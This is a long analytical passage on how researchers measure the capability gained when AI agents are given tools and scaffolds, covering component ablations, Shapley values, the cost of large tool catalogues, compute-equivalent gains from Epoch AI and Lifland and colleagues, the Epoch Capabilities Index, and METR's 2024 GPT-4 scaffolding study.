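Tool use gets more credit than the whole gain of 0.163 because planning and memory lowered the score on average. But the figure for tool use is probably too high, because the tool instructions also told the model how to submit an answer, which put agents without them at a disadvantage unrelated to searching. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes how to reduce this problem by swapping a component for a better version instead of removing it.

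When Liu repeated the main comparisons ten times, tool use alone averaged 0.233, higher than the 0.177 for all five components together. Structured reasoning has a positive Shapley value, but adding it to tool use alone gave a slightly lower score, 0.215, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Liu also warns against building an agent by adding one component at a time and stopping when no further addition helps, but the example given doesn't support the warning. Liu reports that on the GSM8K word problems, this method would stop at tool use alone, with 22% correct, and miss a combination of three components that reaches 43%. In Liu's own table, however, adding reflection to tool use raises the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, so the method would not stop at tool use. It can still fail when two tools help only when used together.

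Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested components by adding them singly. They had an AI agent improve a scaffold over ten rounds, starting from one that offered only a shell. GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then put each improved part into the original scaffold by itself:

| Part added to the original scaffold | Change in points |
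|---|---|
| Memory (12 written lessons) | +5.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 |
| Middleware (forces a final check before finishing) | +2.2 |
| System prompt | −2.3 |
| All four | +7.3 |

The three positive changes sum to 11.1 points, well above 7.3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interact. They argue that the memory, middleware and prompt all lead the agent to recheck its work, so combining them wastes turns. That is plausible, but the totals are weak evidence for it. With the prompt's loss included, the four changes sum to 8.8 points, which exceeds 7.3 by little more than one task out of 89.

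The 3.3-point gain for tools, about three tasks, came from replacing the original scaffold's shell with a more elaborate one that shows hints from nearby files, so it does not measure the value of having tools. The agent that improved the scaffold had also worked on the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that the agent had not used, the whole new scaffold added only 0.4 points. Barbaste and colleagues cite the ablation as evidence that tools, middleware and memory account for the improvement, but the differences are too small to support that conclusion.

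Removing parts one at a time and adding up the losses can give an impossible total. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with parts they could switch off. The smallest model they tested, with 30 billion weights, solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Removing the planning component lowered its score by 11.6 points, and removing every workspace tool except the shell lowered it by 15.0. These losses add up to 26.6 points, more than the agent's entire score, so they can't be separate contributions. Without planning, 69% of the runs ended before the agent had edited a file, so better editing tools could not have helped in those runs.

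Removing a whole group of tools can also have little effect. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate simulated break-ins at a company. A GPT-5.5 agent using a ReAct loop found 91% of the attack events with the full toolset. It found 88% without the tools that do some of the detection themselves, such as one that lists risky users, and 84% with little more than database queries and a threat-intelligence lookup. The precision of its reports barely changed. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the tools had little influence, but the agent missed 16% of attack events with the smallest toolset, up from 9% with the full one, which could matter a good deal to a security team.

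The agent probably got this result because it could still query the database for the same records and do much of the missing analysis itself. The outcome was very different in *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on diagnosing industrial machinery and predicting when it will fail. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks with specialist tools and 25% without them, even though it could still write and run code.

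### How more tools can lower the score

A tool that an agent never needs can still hurt its performance, because the scaffold usually resends the description of every tool with each request. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the model had read the user's request. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models more than 300 tools, with descriptions totaling about 30,000 tokens. A typical task took 11 rounds of tool calls, so the model processed the descriptions 12 times, or about 360,000 tokens in all. If both sides of a comparison have the same token budget, the side with more tools has fewer tokens left for the task.

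Long tool lists also lead models to make wrong choices. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that as tool descriptions filled more of the prompt, models more often chose unsuitable tools and wrote invalid requests, and the share of cases in which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The PHMForge tasks include a few plausible but unsuitable tools as decoys, and removing these raised the completion rate by 12.4 points. Many of the failures came from superficial matches, such as calling a weather tool whenever a question mentioned "environmental conditions".

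Estimates of the damage vary widely. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Kate and colleagues with 49 to 741 tools, in which performance fell by 7% to 85%. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight decline as the number of candidate tools grew. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), the accuracy of five models stayed flat however many of the alternatives were decoys, even when the decoys shared names with real tools.

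The number of tools may matter less than how easy they are to tell apart. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, which it attributed to near-duplicates crowding out the right tool. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), clearer descriptions reduced the loss from adding up to 150 tools by 29%.

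An evaluator therefore can't assume that the largest toolset gives the highest score. Vercel's developers deleted tools that hurt performance, and an attacker can do the same. For misuse, the score of the best subset matters most, and Shapley values can obscure it because they divide up the score of the full set.

### Having to find the right tools

When a tool catalogue is too long to show in full, the scaffold searches it and gives the model a shortlist, which may leave out a tool the task requires. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. With 2,000, the descriptions did not fit in the model's input, and the agent given the full list failed every task. A shortlist did fit, but the search found only 65% of the needed tools among 200 and 44% among 2,000. If a task needs five tools and a search finds each one independently 65% of the time, it will find all five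 only 12% of the time.

An agent does much better when it can recover from a bad shortlist. With 2,000 tools, success rose from 40% to 90% when, after a failed search, the scaffold let the agent write code against the whole catalogue and then make at most two requests for more tools. The test had only ten tasks, so these rates are rough. Search errors are probably common elsewhere too. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* cites another 2025 benchmark, with 527 tools, in which they caused about half of all failures.

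Most tool evaluations give the agent a short list of tools that includes everything it needs. PHMForge also has a harder mode in which the agent receives only the question and must find both the tools and the data. Opus 4.6 completed 74.6% of tasks when the prompt contained the data, and 53.3% when it had to find and load the right dataset itself. Li, Feng and colleagues attribute this 21.3-point gap to finding data, and give no separate figure for finding tools. The 12.4 points lost to decoys reflect choosing from a short list, which is easier than searching a catalogue.

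The right test condition depends on the user. Someone who assembles a toolkit for one kind of attack finds the right tools in advance, so the score with those tools supplied is more relevant. A general-purpose agent connected to a large public catalogue has to search for the right tools, so a test that supplies them will overstate what the agent can do.

### Whether returns to scaffolding level off

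Liu proposes that extra components matter less as models improve, much as Starace had predicted for scaffolds. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tool use alone beat all five components together by 32%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the best combination beat all five together by 19%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

The evidence is weak, however. Only the smallest Llama model had repeated runs, and a larger one did benefit from an extra component. Adding reflection to tool use raised the 70-billion-weight model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, which is higher than any of Haiku's scores. Something else in the test, perhaps the limit of four reasoning steps, may have lowered Haiku's scores with every scaffold.

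Fan and colleagues provide a better test, comparing a shell alone with a shell plus seven tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | With seven more tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only | With seven more tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 10.2% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 42.4% | 44.0% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
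| Nemotron-3 550B | 69.4% | 65.8% | 50.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 45.4% | 68.6% | 43.8% | 37.1% |

As the Nemotron models get larger, the gain on SWE-bench Verified falls from 15 points to about 2, then becomes a loss of nearly 4. The smallest model often failed with the shell alone because it kept calling tools it didn't have. But the Mistral model gained 23 points, even though it is about as good at these tasks as the largest Nemotron model when it has all the tools. The gain seems to depend on a model's habits from training as well as its general ability.

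The gains from the scaffold that Lin and colleagues' agent produced do not steadily decline as starting scores rise either. The scaffold added 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started at 51.7%, and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which started at 36.5%.

All seven of the extra tools in Fan and colleagues' test only make it more convenient to do things a capable model can do with a shell, so their benefit should shrink as models improve, as Incalmo's has begun to. There is much less reason to expect this of a tool that provides new information or a computation the model can't easily reproduce, and PHMForge's specialist tools still raised Opus 4.6's score by 56 points.

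### Designs for when there are too many combinations

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one factor at a time in most cases, and testing combinations when the budget allows. One-factor tests also show which combinations deserve attention, and they need relatively few runs. For twenty tools, an evaluator can test the baseline, the full set, each tool added singly and each tool removed singly, which makes 42 toolsets. If a tool adds little by itself but removing it from the full set lowers performance a lot, it probably depends on another tool. If it adds a lot by itself but removing it lowers performance only a little, it probably has a substitute. These tests can miss a tool that both depends on another tool and has a substitute, because the two effects may cancel.

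The evaluator can then group tools by function, for example by putting all the web search tools together. Five groups make 32 possible toolsets, the same number that Liu tested, and testing all of them gives exact Shapley values for the groups. Tools that can substitute for each other should go in the same group, so that removing the group removes the whole function. If a group matters, the evaluator can split it and test its members.

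Twenty tools also make 190 pairs, too many to test them all thoroughly. The best candidates are pairs in which one tool's output is the other's input, or which agents often use together in successful runs. Each pair needs four scores: neither tool, each one alone, and both. The interaction is:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In the first example, this is 50 − 12 − 15 + 10, or 33 points. Estimating it takes more data than estimating a simple gain because the formula combines four noisy scores. With 86 tasks, success rates near 50% and independent errors, the 95% interval extends about 21 points either way, although running the same tasks in all four setups usually narrows it. Estimates of small interactions can be unstable. In a single run by Liu, structured reasoning and reflection seemed to strengthen each other's effects when the agent also had tools, with an interaction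 of 0.126, but the estimate fell to 0.045 when Liu averaged ten runs.

A fractional design tests a balanced selection of tool combinations and estimates each tool's effect as the average score with it minus the average score without it. However, an interaction between two tools can look like the effect of a third. Suppose tools A and B behave as in the first example and tool C does nothing. An evaluator tests A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together, and gets 12%, 15%, 10% and 50%. The average is 30% with C and 13.5% without it, so C appears to add 16.5 points. Testing the other four combinations gives −16.5 points for C, and averaging the two estimates gives the correct answer of zero.

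Larger fractional designs can prevent this error. For twenty tools, 40 well-chosen toolsets are enough to separate each tool's own effect from the interactions between pairs. But they can't show which pairs interact, and an effect that requires three tools together can still distort the results.

Random sampling is another option. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values for eight tools from about 130 toolsets instead of 256. At the same sampling rate, twenty tools would still require more than 500,000 toolsets. Adding tools one at a time in random orders is more practical, since 100 orders of twenty tools involve at most about 1,900 toolsets. *AgentSHAP* also scores each answer by its similarity to the answer the agent gives with all its tools, whether or not that answer is correct. To divide up a gain in capability, an evaluator would have to score whether the agent succeeds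 at the task instead.

Designs that test few combinations work best when most effects add up. Liu's data are only weak evidence that the smaller effects do. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each component explains 92% of the variation between the 32 combinations, and it predicts left-out combinations better than a formula that includes every pair of components. But in Liu's table of scores, whether the model has tool use accounts for about 86% of the variation by itself.

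## Converting the gain into training compute

Shapley values can divide a gain on one benchmark, but they don't help compare gains on different benchmarks. For instance, they can't show whether tools helped more in Liu's question-answering test or in Fan and colleagues' programming test.

Epoch AI's December 2023 survey, with Tom Davidson as lead author, proposed training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a common unit. Earlier research had found that models trained with more compute tend to improve fairly predictably on many kinds of task. The unit also suited forecasters, who already tracked the growth of training compute, and regulators, who were considering rules for the largest training runs.

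### The four steps

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to improve its score as much as the enhancement did. Finding it takes four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the same model's score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
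4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% alone and 55% with a calculator. If a model of the same kind needs 5 × 10²⁴ operations to score 55% alone, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Step 3 is the hard one because the larger model often doesn't exist. Epoch AI used only other researchers' published results. It mostly looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Where it found no such pair but had scores for several model sizes, it could fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it.

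### Two worked cases

Toolformer is a 2023 language model with 6.7 billion weights, trained to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.5 × 10²² operations to train and that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took 3.1 × 10²³, about 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. On question answering it beat OPT, a model with about 7 times its training compute, so the gain there is more than 7. It did not translate significantly better despite having a translation system, so the gain there is about 1.

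The other case is process-based checking, which uses a fitted line instead of a direct comparison. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the most promising one. Developers can train the verifier on whether each final answer was right, or they can pay people to mark every step of the reasoning. Marking every step raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. With the ordinary answer-based verifier, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from marking the steps is:

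200^(8/20) ≈ 8

More generally, if multiplying the compute by R adds D points and the enhancement adds d points, the gain is R^(d/D). Small errors in the scores change the gain considerably. If marking the steps had added 6 points, the gain would be 5, and if it had added 10, the gain would be 14.

### What the survey found for tools

| Tools added | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
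| Toolformer's five tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 |
| Toolformer's five tools | Question answering | More than 7 |
| Toolformer's five tools | Translation | About 1 (no gain) |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Questions needing long answers | About 13 |
| Web browser, plus choosing the best of several answers | TruthfulQA | More than 220 |
| Lookup of similar text (RETRO) | Predicting Wikipedia text | 43 |
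| Lookup of similar text (RETRO) | Predicting general web text | 8 to 17 |
| Lookup of similar text (RETRO) | Two other text collections | Almost none |

The figure of 13 for the browser comes from comparing versions of WebGPT that could all browse but had learned from different numbers of human demonstrations, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 billion weights to 175 billion. The figure of 220 compares a browsing model with a plain one, but it combines the effect of the browser with that of a second enhancement. TruthfulQA is also an unusual test, built around popular misconceptions that larger models of the time tended to repeat more often than smaller ones did.

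Training a model to use these tools added little to the original training compute, about 0.1% for Toolformer, about 0.01% for WebGPT and less than 3.3% for RETRO. Epoch AI lists no increase in inference compute for Toolformer or WebGPT, which is probably too low for WebGPT because it has to process the pages it opens. Other enhancements use far more compute to run. LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible sequences of actions, multiplied inference compute by about 80 on a programming benchmark, and having a verifier choose among 100 solutions multiplied it by about 200.

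These figures also leave out labour. Training the process-based verifier took only about 0.001% as much compute as training the original model, but people had to mark 800,000 steps of reasoning. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work.

### Lower bounds that may be too high

Toolformer's "more than 20" is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so matching it without tools might take an even larger model. But the bound holds only if the comparison is fair, and some of Toolformer's advantage may have nothing to do with tools. Toolformer started from GPT-J, which differed from GPT-3 in training data and design as well as size.

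The definition also assumes that developers trained the models compute-optimally, meaning that no other balance between model size and training text would have reached the same score with less compute. GPT-3 was far from optimal, since it was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per weight and later research recommended about 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses a standard formula that relates a model's size and training text to its error in predicting text. By that formula, a well-balanced model could match GPT-3's error with about a third of the compute. Using that model for the comparison would lower Toolformer's bound from 20 to about 7. This estimate is rough because prediction error is only loosely related to scores on particular benchmarks.

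Epoch AI found a similar problem with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step. Data from Google's PaLM models, some of which had too little training text for their size, gave gains of about 9 or more on several benchmarks. Data from newer models gave gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, partly because most of those benchmarks involved less mathematics. On the eighth, the figure was 0.05, although step-by-step reasoning clearly helped the largest model. Without it, that model had done worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the result was meaningless.

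Selection also pushes the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when it outperforms that model. When a benchmark offered several valid comparisons, Epoch AI usually kept the one with the highest gain. This is a sensible way to get the tightest lower bound if the gain is the same for models of every size, but otherwise it favours the size at which the enhancement helps most.

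### Where the unit breaks down

In the expression R^(d/D), the benefit of extra compute is the denominator of the exponent. A tool therefore looks enormously powerful on any benchmark where extra compute does little. For a tool that always adds 8 points, the results would be:

| Points gained from 200 times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of the tool |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 5 | 4,800 |
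| 1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0 | Infinite |

Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. It also used majority voting, which means writing many solutions and submitting the most common answer. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of its training compute. It estimated that Minerva's gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1,200,000 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and by 6 on the easier word problems of GSM8K. Epoch AI called some of these estimates implausibly high and took them as a sign that the straight line did not describe how scores grow with compute.

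An estimate that looks more reasonable can still be poorly supported. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold, and GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 times the training compute. Epoch AI combined these figures to estimate that the gain from LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. A 12-point gap between the two GPT models would have given about 1,800, and an 18-point gap about 150.

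For some tasks, such as sending an email, no amount of training compute is equivalent to the tool. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, gives the example of GPT-6, which was still hypothetical at the time. Without internet access, it would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. Epoch AI left out many agent scaffolds for this reason and suggested comparing one agent with another instead of with a bare model. This avoids an infinite result but answers a narrower question, since both agents already have tools. Training compute therefore can't measure the gain from the tools that add the most, which are those that make a task possible at all.

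### Adding gains up over time

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much all the available enhancements add in total, and how quickly that total grows. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk. They described the result as incomplete, with a lot of guesswork, and said they published it to get feedback.

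They first adjusted each published gain to an imaginary "average task". For example, they put WebGPT's gain on question answering at 20, then cut it to 8 because the browser would help much less with most other tasks.

Next they had to combine enhancements that overlap. If two enhancements worked independently, their gains would multiply, so gains of 8 and 2 would make 16. But a model that can already search the web benefits less from a second way of looking up text. Lifland and colleagues therefore raised each added gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they called its composability. An exponent of 1 means that the new gain multiplies in full, and an exponent of 0 means that it adds nothing. For tools, the running total was:

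- WebGPT: 8
- With RETRO, a gain of 2 and composability 0.2: 8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 9
- With Toolformer, a gain of 7 and composability 0.3: 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

Multiplying the three gains in full would have given 112. The exponents were guesses based on how similar the methods seemed.

Lifland and colleagues did the same for four other categories and ended with totals of 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. To combine the categories, they sorted them from largest to smallest and used a single constant, M:

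total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The largest category counts in full, and each later one counts for less. With their preferred constant of 0.6, the calculation is 169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13, or about 45,000. They also considered other constants:

| Constant M | Final total | Growth in orders of magnitude a year | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
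| 0.45 | About 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | About 45,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | About 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Lifland and colleagues got the growth rates by fitting a line to the total at different dates, as new methods appeared. Three years of growth would multiply the total by about 63 at the lowest rate and about 63,000 at the highest. A range this wide would give a developer little guidance in choosing a safety margin.

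In this calculation, tools multiply the total by only 1.4 when the constant is 0.6, because they are the smallest category and so get the smallest exponent. Tools rank so low because the calculation uses the "average task", which gives little weight to anything that helps a lot in only a few areas. The result could be badly wrong for a harm that depends on one of those areas.

The total for better training data also seems to contain a mistake. The running total starts at 30, and Lifland and colleagues gave the next two methods a composability of 0, so it should have stayed at 30. In their table it rises to 134 without explanation. Using their exponents, the category's final figure should be about 38 instead of 169, which would lower the overall total from 45,000 to about 19,000.

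### Whether gains multiply

Lifland and colleagues had very little evidence on how enhancements combine. On HotpotQA, ReAct alone added 9 points, LATS alone added 39, and the two together added 49, although they had expected LATS to make the simpler ReAct loop redundant. When they converted the gains to compute, the two multiplied with no loss from overlap. This result comes from one benchmark, and the conversion used the same uncertain 15-point gap between the two GPT models.

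Gundlach and colleagues later tested combinations properly, though for changes to how developers train models, not for tools. They trained small models with one component changed at a time, then with several changed together. Four improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 3.55 gave a combined gain of only 1.33. For a longer list, which included replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that nearly all language models now use, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They suggest that parts designed for one system work badly in another, much as an engine from a 1910s car would perform worse in a modern car than in the original. Removing a single modern part would therefore reduce performance by more than the part really contributes. This resembles Fan and colleagues' result, in which the losses added up to more than the agent's whole score.

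The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the combined gain from the four improvements was 2.7, much closer to 3.55. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for tools, with models trained at several levels of compute.

Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the unit itself. They thought it was somewhat useful for small changes, but that a very high figure was only slight evidence of high performance and could easily mean that extra compute had stopped helping. They tentatively recommended studying trends in raw performance instead, which leads to forecasting benchmark scores directly.

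### The unit in later reports and forecasts

Later writing nevertheless repeated the survey's numbers, usually without the variation between tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review written for governments, states that enhancements generally use less than 1% of the original training compute and improve a model about as much as 5 times the training compute would. This is a fair summary of the methods covered, but it omits Toolformer's range across tasks, from 1 to more than 20 times the training compute.

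*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats post-training enhancements as a steady source of growth. It estimates that more compute and better training methods gave GPT-4 100,000 to a million times the "effective" training compute of GPT-2, or nearly ten million times with post-training enhancements included. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these enhancements provide a further threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for this figure. It also concludes that outsiders can't reliably estimate a trend for post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it.

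Epoch AI has also applied the unit to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successor, o1. On a set of difficult science questions, they estimated that it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several models and benchmarks, they estimated a gain of roughly 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

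This method avoids the straight line that produced 1,200,000, but it has the same difficulty separating an enhancement from the budget that comes with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended reasoning mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. A tool can have the same effect, since an agent that reads web pages or runs code several times also does more computation on each task. Ho and Berg add that a very large gain may correspond to a model nobody could train, because there isn't enough text.

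Better methods steadily reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so the unit of measurement keeps changing. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests the reduction might be 60-fold for later developers reaching a level that someone has already achieved. A tool with a gain of 5 would equal about eight months of progress at 10 times a year, less than five months at 60, and more than two years at 2.

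### A gain that changes with scale

The survey reported each gain as a single number, measured on whatever size of model the original researchers had used, and warned that larger models might gain more or less. If the gain does change with size, its definition also becomes ambiguous. Suppose a plain model's score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the same model's score with a tool rises 15. At 100 units of compute, the plain model scores 20 and the model with the tool scores 30. The plain model needs 1,000 units to score 30, ten times as much, so the gain is 10. But the model with the tool needs only about 22 units to score 20, so the gain could also reasonably be reported as 4.6, the factor by which the tool cuts the compute needed for that score.

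Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by replacing the single number with a function, f(C). A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with C/f(C). They found that many improvements had a roughly constant effect, but switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of prediction error and 29 at a lower one. The experiments used very small models and did not cover scaffolding. The function is also undefined where one method stops improving, so it doesn't solve the problem of tasks that are impossible without a tool.

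They also showed that a measured rate of progress can depend entirely on the reference model. The same series of increasingly large modern models improves in compute efficiency by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and by 0% a year compared with a standard transformer. The modern design always needs half as much compute as the transformer, but its saving over the LSTM grows because LSTMs fall further behind at larger scales. A forecaster could be misled in the same way about tools by comparing each year's best agent with a bare model from 2022. The measured gain might keep rising even if new tools added nothing to the agents people already had.

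### Using the Epoch Capabilities Index

A different approach is to measure capability first and convert it into compute afterwards, if at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted the S-shaped formula given earlier, which relates a model's capability to a benchmark's difficulty and slope, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no information about training compute. A second equation then links the two:

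capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b is higher for better training methods, and k is the capability gained per unit of log compute. If an enhancement raises capability by ΔC, its compute-equivalent gain is e^(ΔC/k).

Suppose a tool raises a model's score from 50% to 70% on a benchmark with a slope of 3 (an invented value). That is a rise of 0.85 in log-odds, and dividing by the slope gives 0.28 units of capability. With the average k of 0.168, the gain is equivalent to about 5 times as much training compute. The estimates of k came from only three families of Llama models and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the gain between 4 and 10 times. The same uncertainty affected Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast training methods improve, which ranged from 1 to 50 times a year around a central figure of 6.

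An evaluator can skip this conversion and compare the 0.28 units with past progress between models. The gap between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5 was about 1.05 units, and the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. The tool would be worth about a quarter of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about six months of progress at that rate. These comparisons don't need k, but they still rely on the assumption, which Lewis questioned, that a step of one unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

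The index also makes an infinite result less likely, because k reflects performance on many benchmarks, so a single benchmark where more compute doesn't help has little influence on it. However, Ho and colleagues excluded any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. To place an agent with a debugger on the scale properly, an evaluator would have to run it on a wide range of tests, including many where a debugger is useless. The average gain would then be small, even if the debugger made the agent much better at finding software flaws. Using the gain from one benchmark, as in the example above, has the opposite problem of treating a special skill as general capability.

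Even without tools, a single overall score omits a lot about a model's capabilities. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable led a separate software engineering index by 167 to 164. (These scores are on the index's public scale, which, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.) A specialised index of this kind would be better for measuring the gain from adding a debugger.

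The index also can't serve as a no-tools baseline. Many of the underlying scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so they already include some benefit from scaffolds and tools. Adding a tool's measured gain to a model's published score could count part of that benefit twice.

### More than one kind of compute

When the survey appeared, "training compute" mostly meant pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint formula for the two and finds that reinforcement learning contributes more directly to success on a single attempt, while the chance of at least one success in several attempts depends more on the scale of pretraining. A tool that raises the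 single-attempt score could therefore be equivalent to a small amount of reinforcement learning or a very large amount of pretraining. The relationship held over the range of compute studied, but the paper warns against assuming that it holds in general.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do what a scaffold used to do for it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested agents on machine learning engineering. A scaffold that searched systematically through possible solutions helped weaker models, but stronger ones did at least as well in a plain loop. The paper hypothesizes that a scaffold's benefit depends more on how much training a model has had as a coding agent than on the model's size. If so, two models with the same total training compute could gain very different amounts from the same scaffold.

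Researchers might be able to measure the equivalent training compute directly by training models without a scaffold until one matches a smaller model that has one. Some of the larger student models in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* did match a smaller model with a scaffold. The experiment would have to hold the length of reasoning fixed to give an answer in training compute alone.

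A more basic objection to expressing every gain as compute is that it can hide whether a tool makes new tasks possible. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models that treat research effort as a single quantity, under which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A faster search program raises efficiency by letting an agent do the same work with less compute, while a connection to laboratory equipment raises capability by letting it do something it could not do before. Two tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 might differ in this way, and someone assessing a dangerous task would need to know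 which one made it possible.

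## Forecasting what later tools will unlock

Tadepalli's distinction is fairly easy to apply to an existing tool, because an evaluator can test which tasks the tool makes possible. Someone deciding whether to release a model also has to allow for tools that nobody has built yet, estimating their effect from how much past improvements added and how fast scores have been rising.

### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

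In 2024 METR tried to estimate how much more an outsider could get out of a model with modest effort. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including building web servers, repairing broken computers, answering GAIA questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used these tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

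METR first compared versions of GPT-4 using the same simple scaffold, which provided only a command line and Python. The raw model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version solved 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25), about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

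METR then tested the June 2023 model with three increasingly elaborate scaffolds, which roughly followed a year of METR's development work. The first used OpenAI's format for calling functions. The next added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. The last had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

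The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of ±6 points. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so a year of scaffold work may have added nothing or may have raised the success rate by half.

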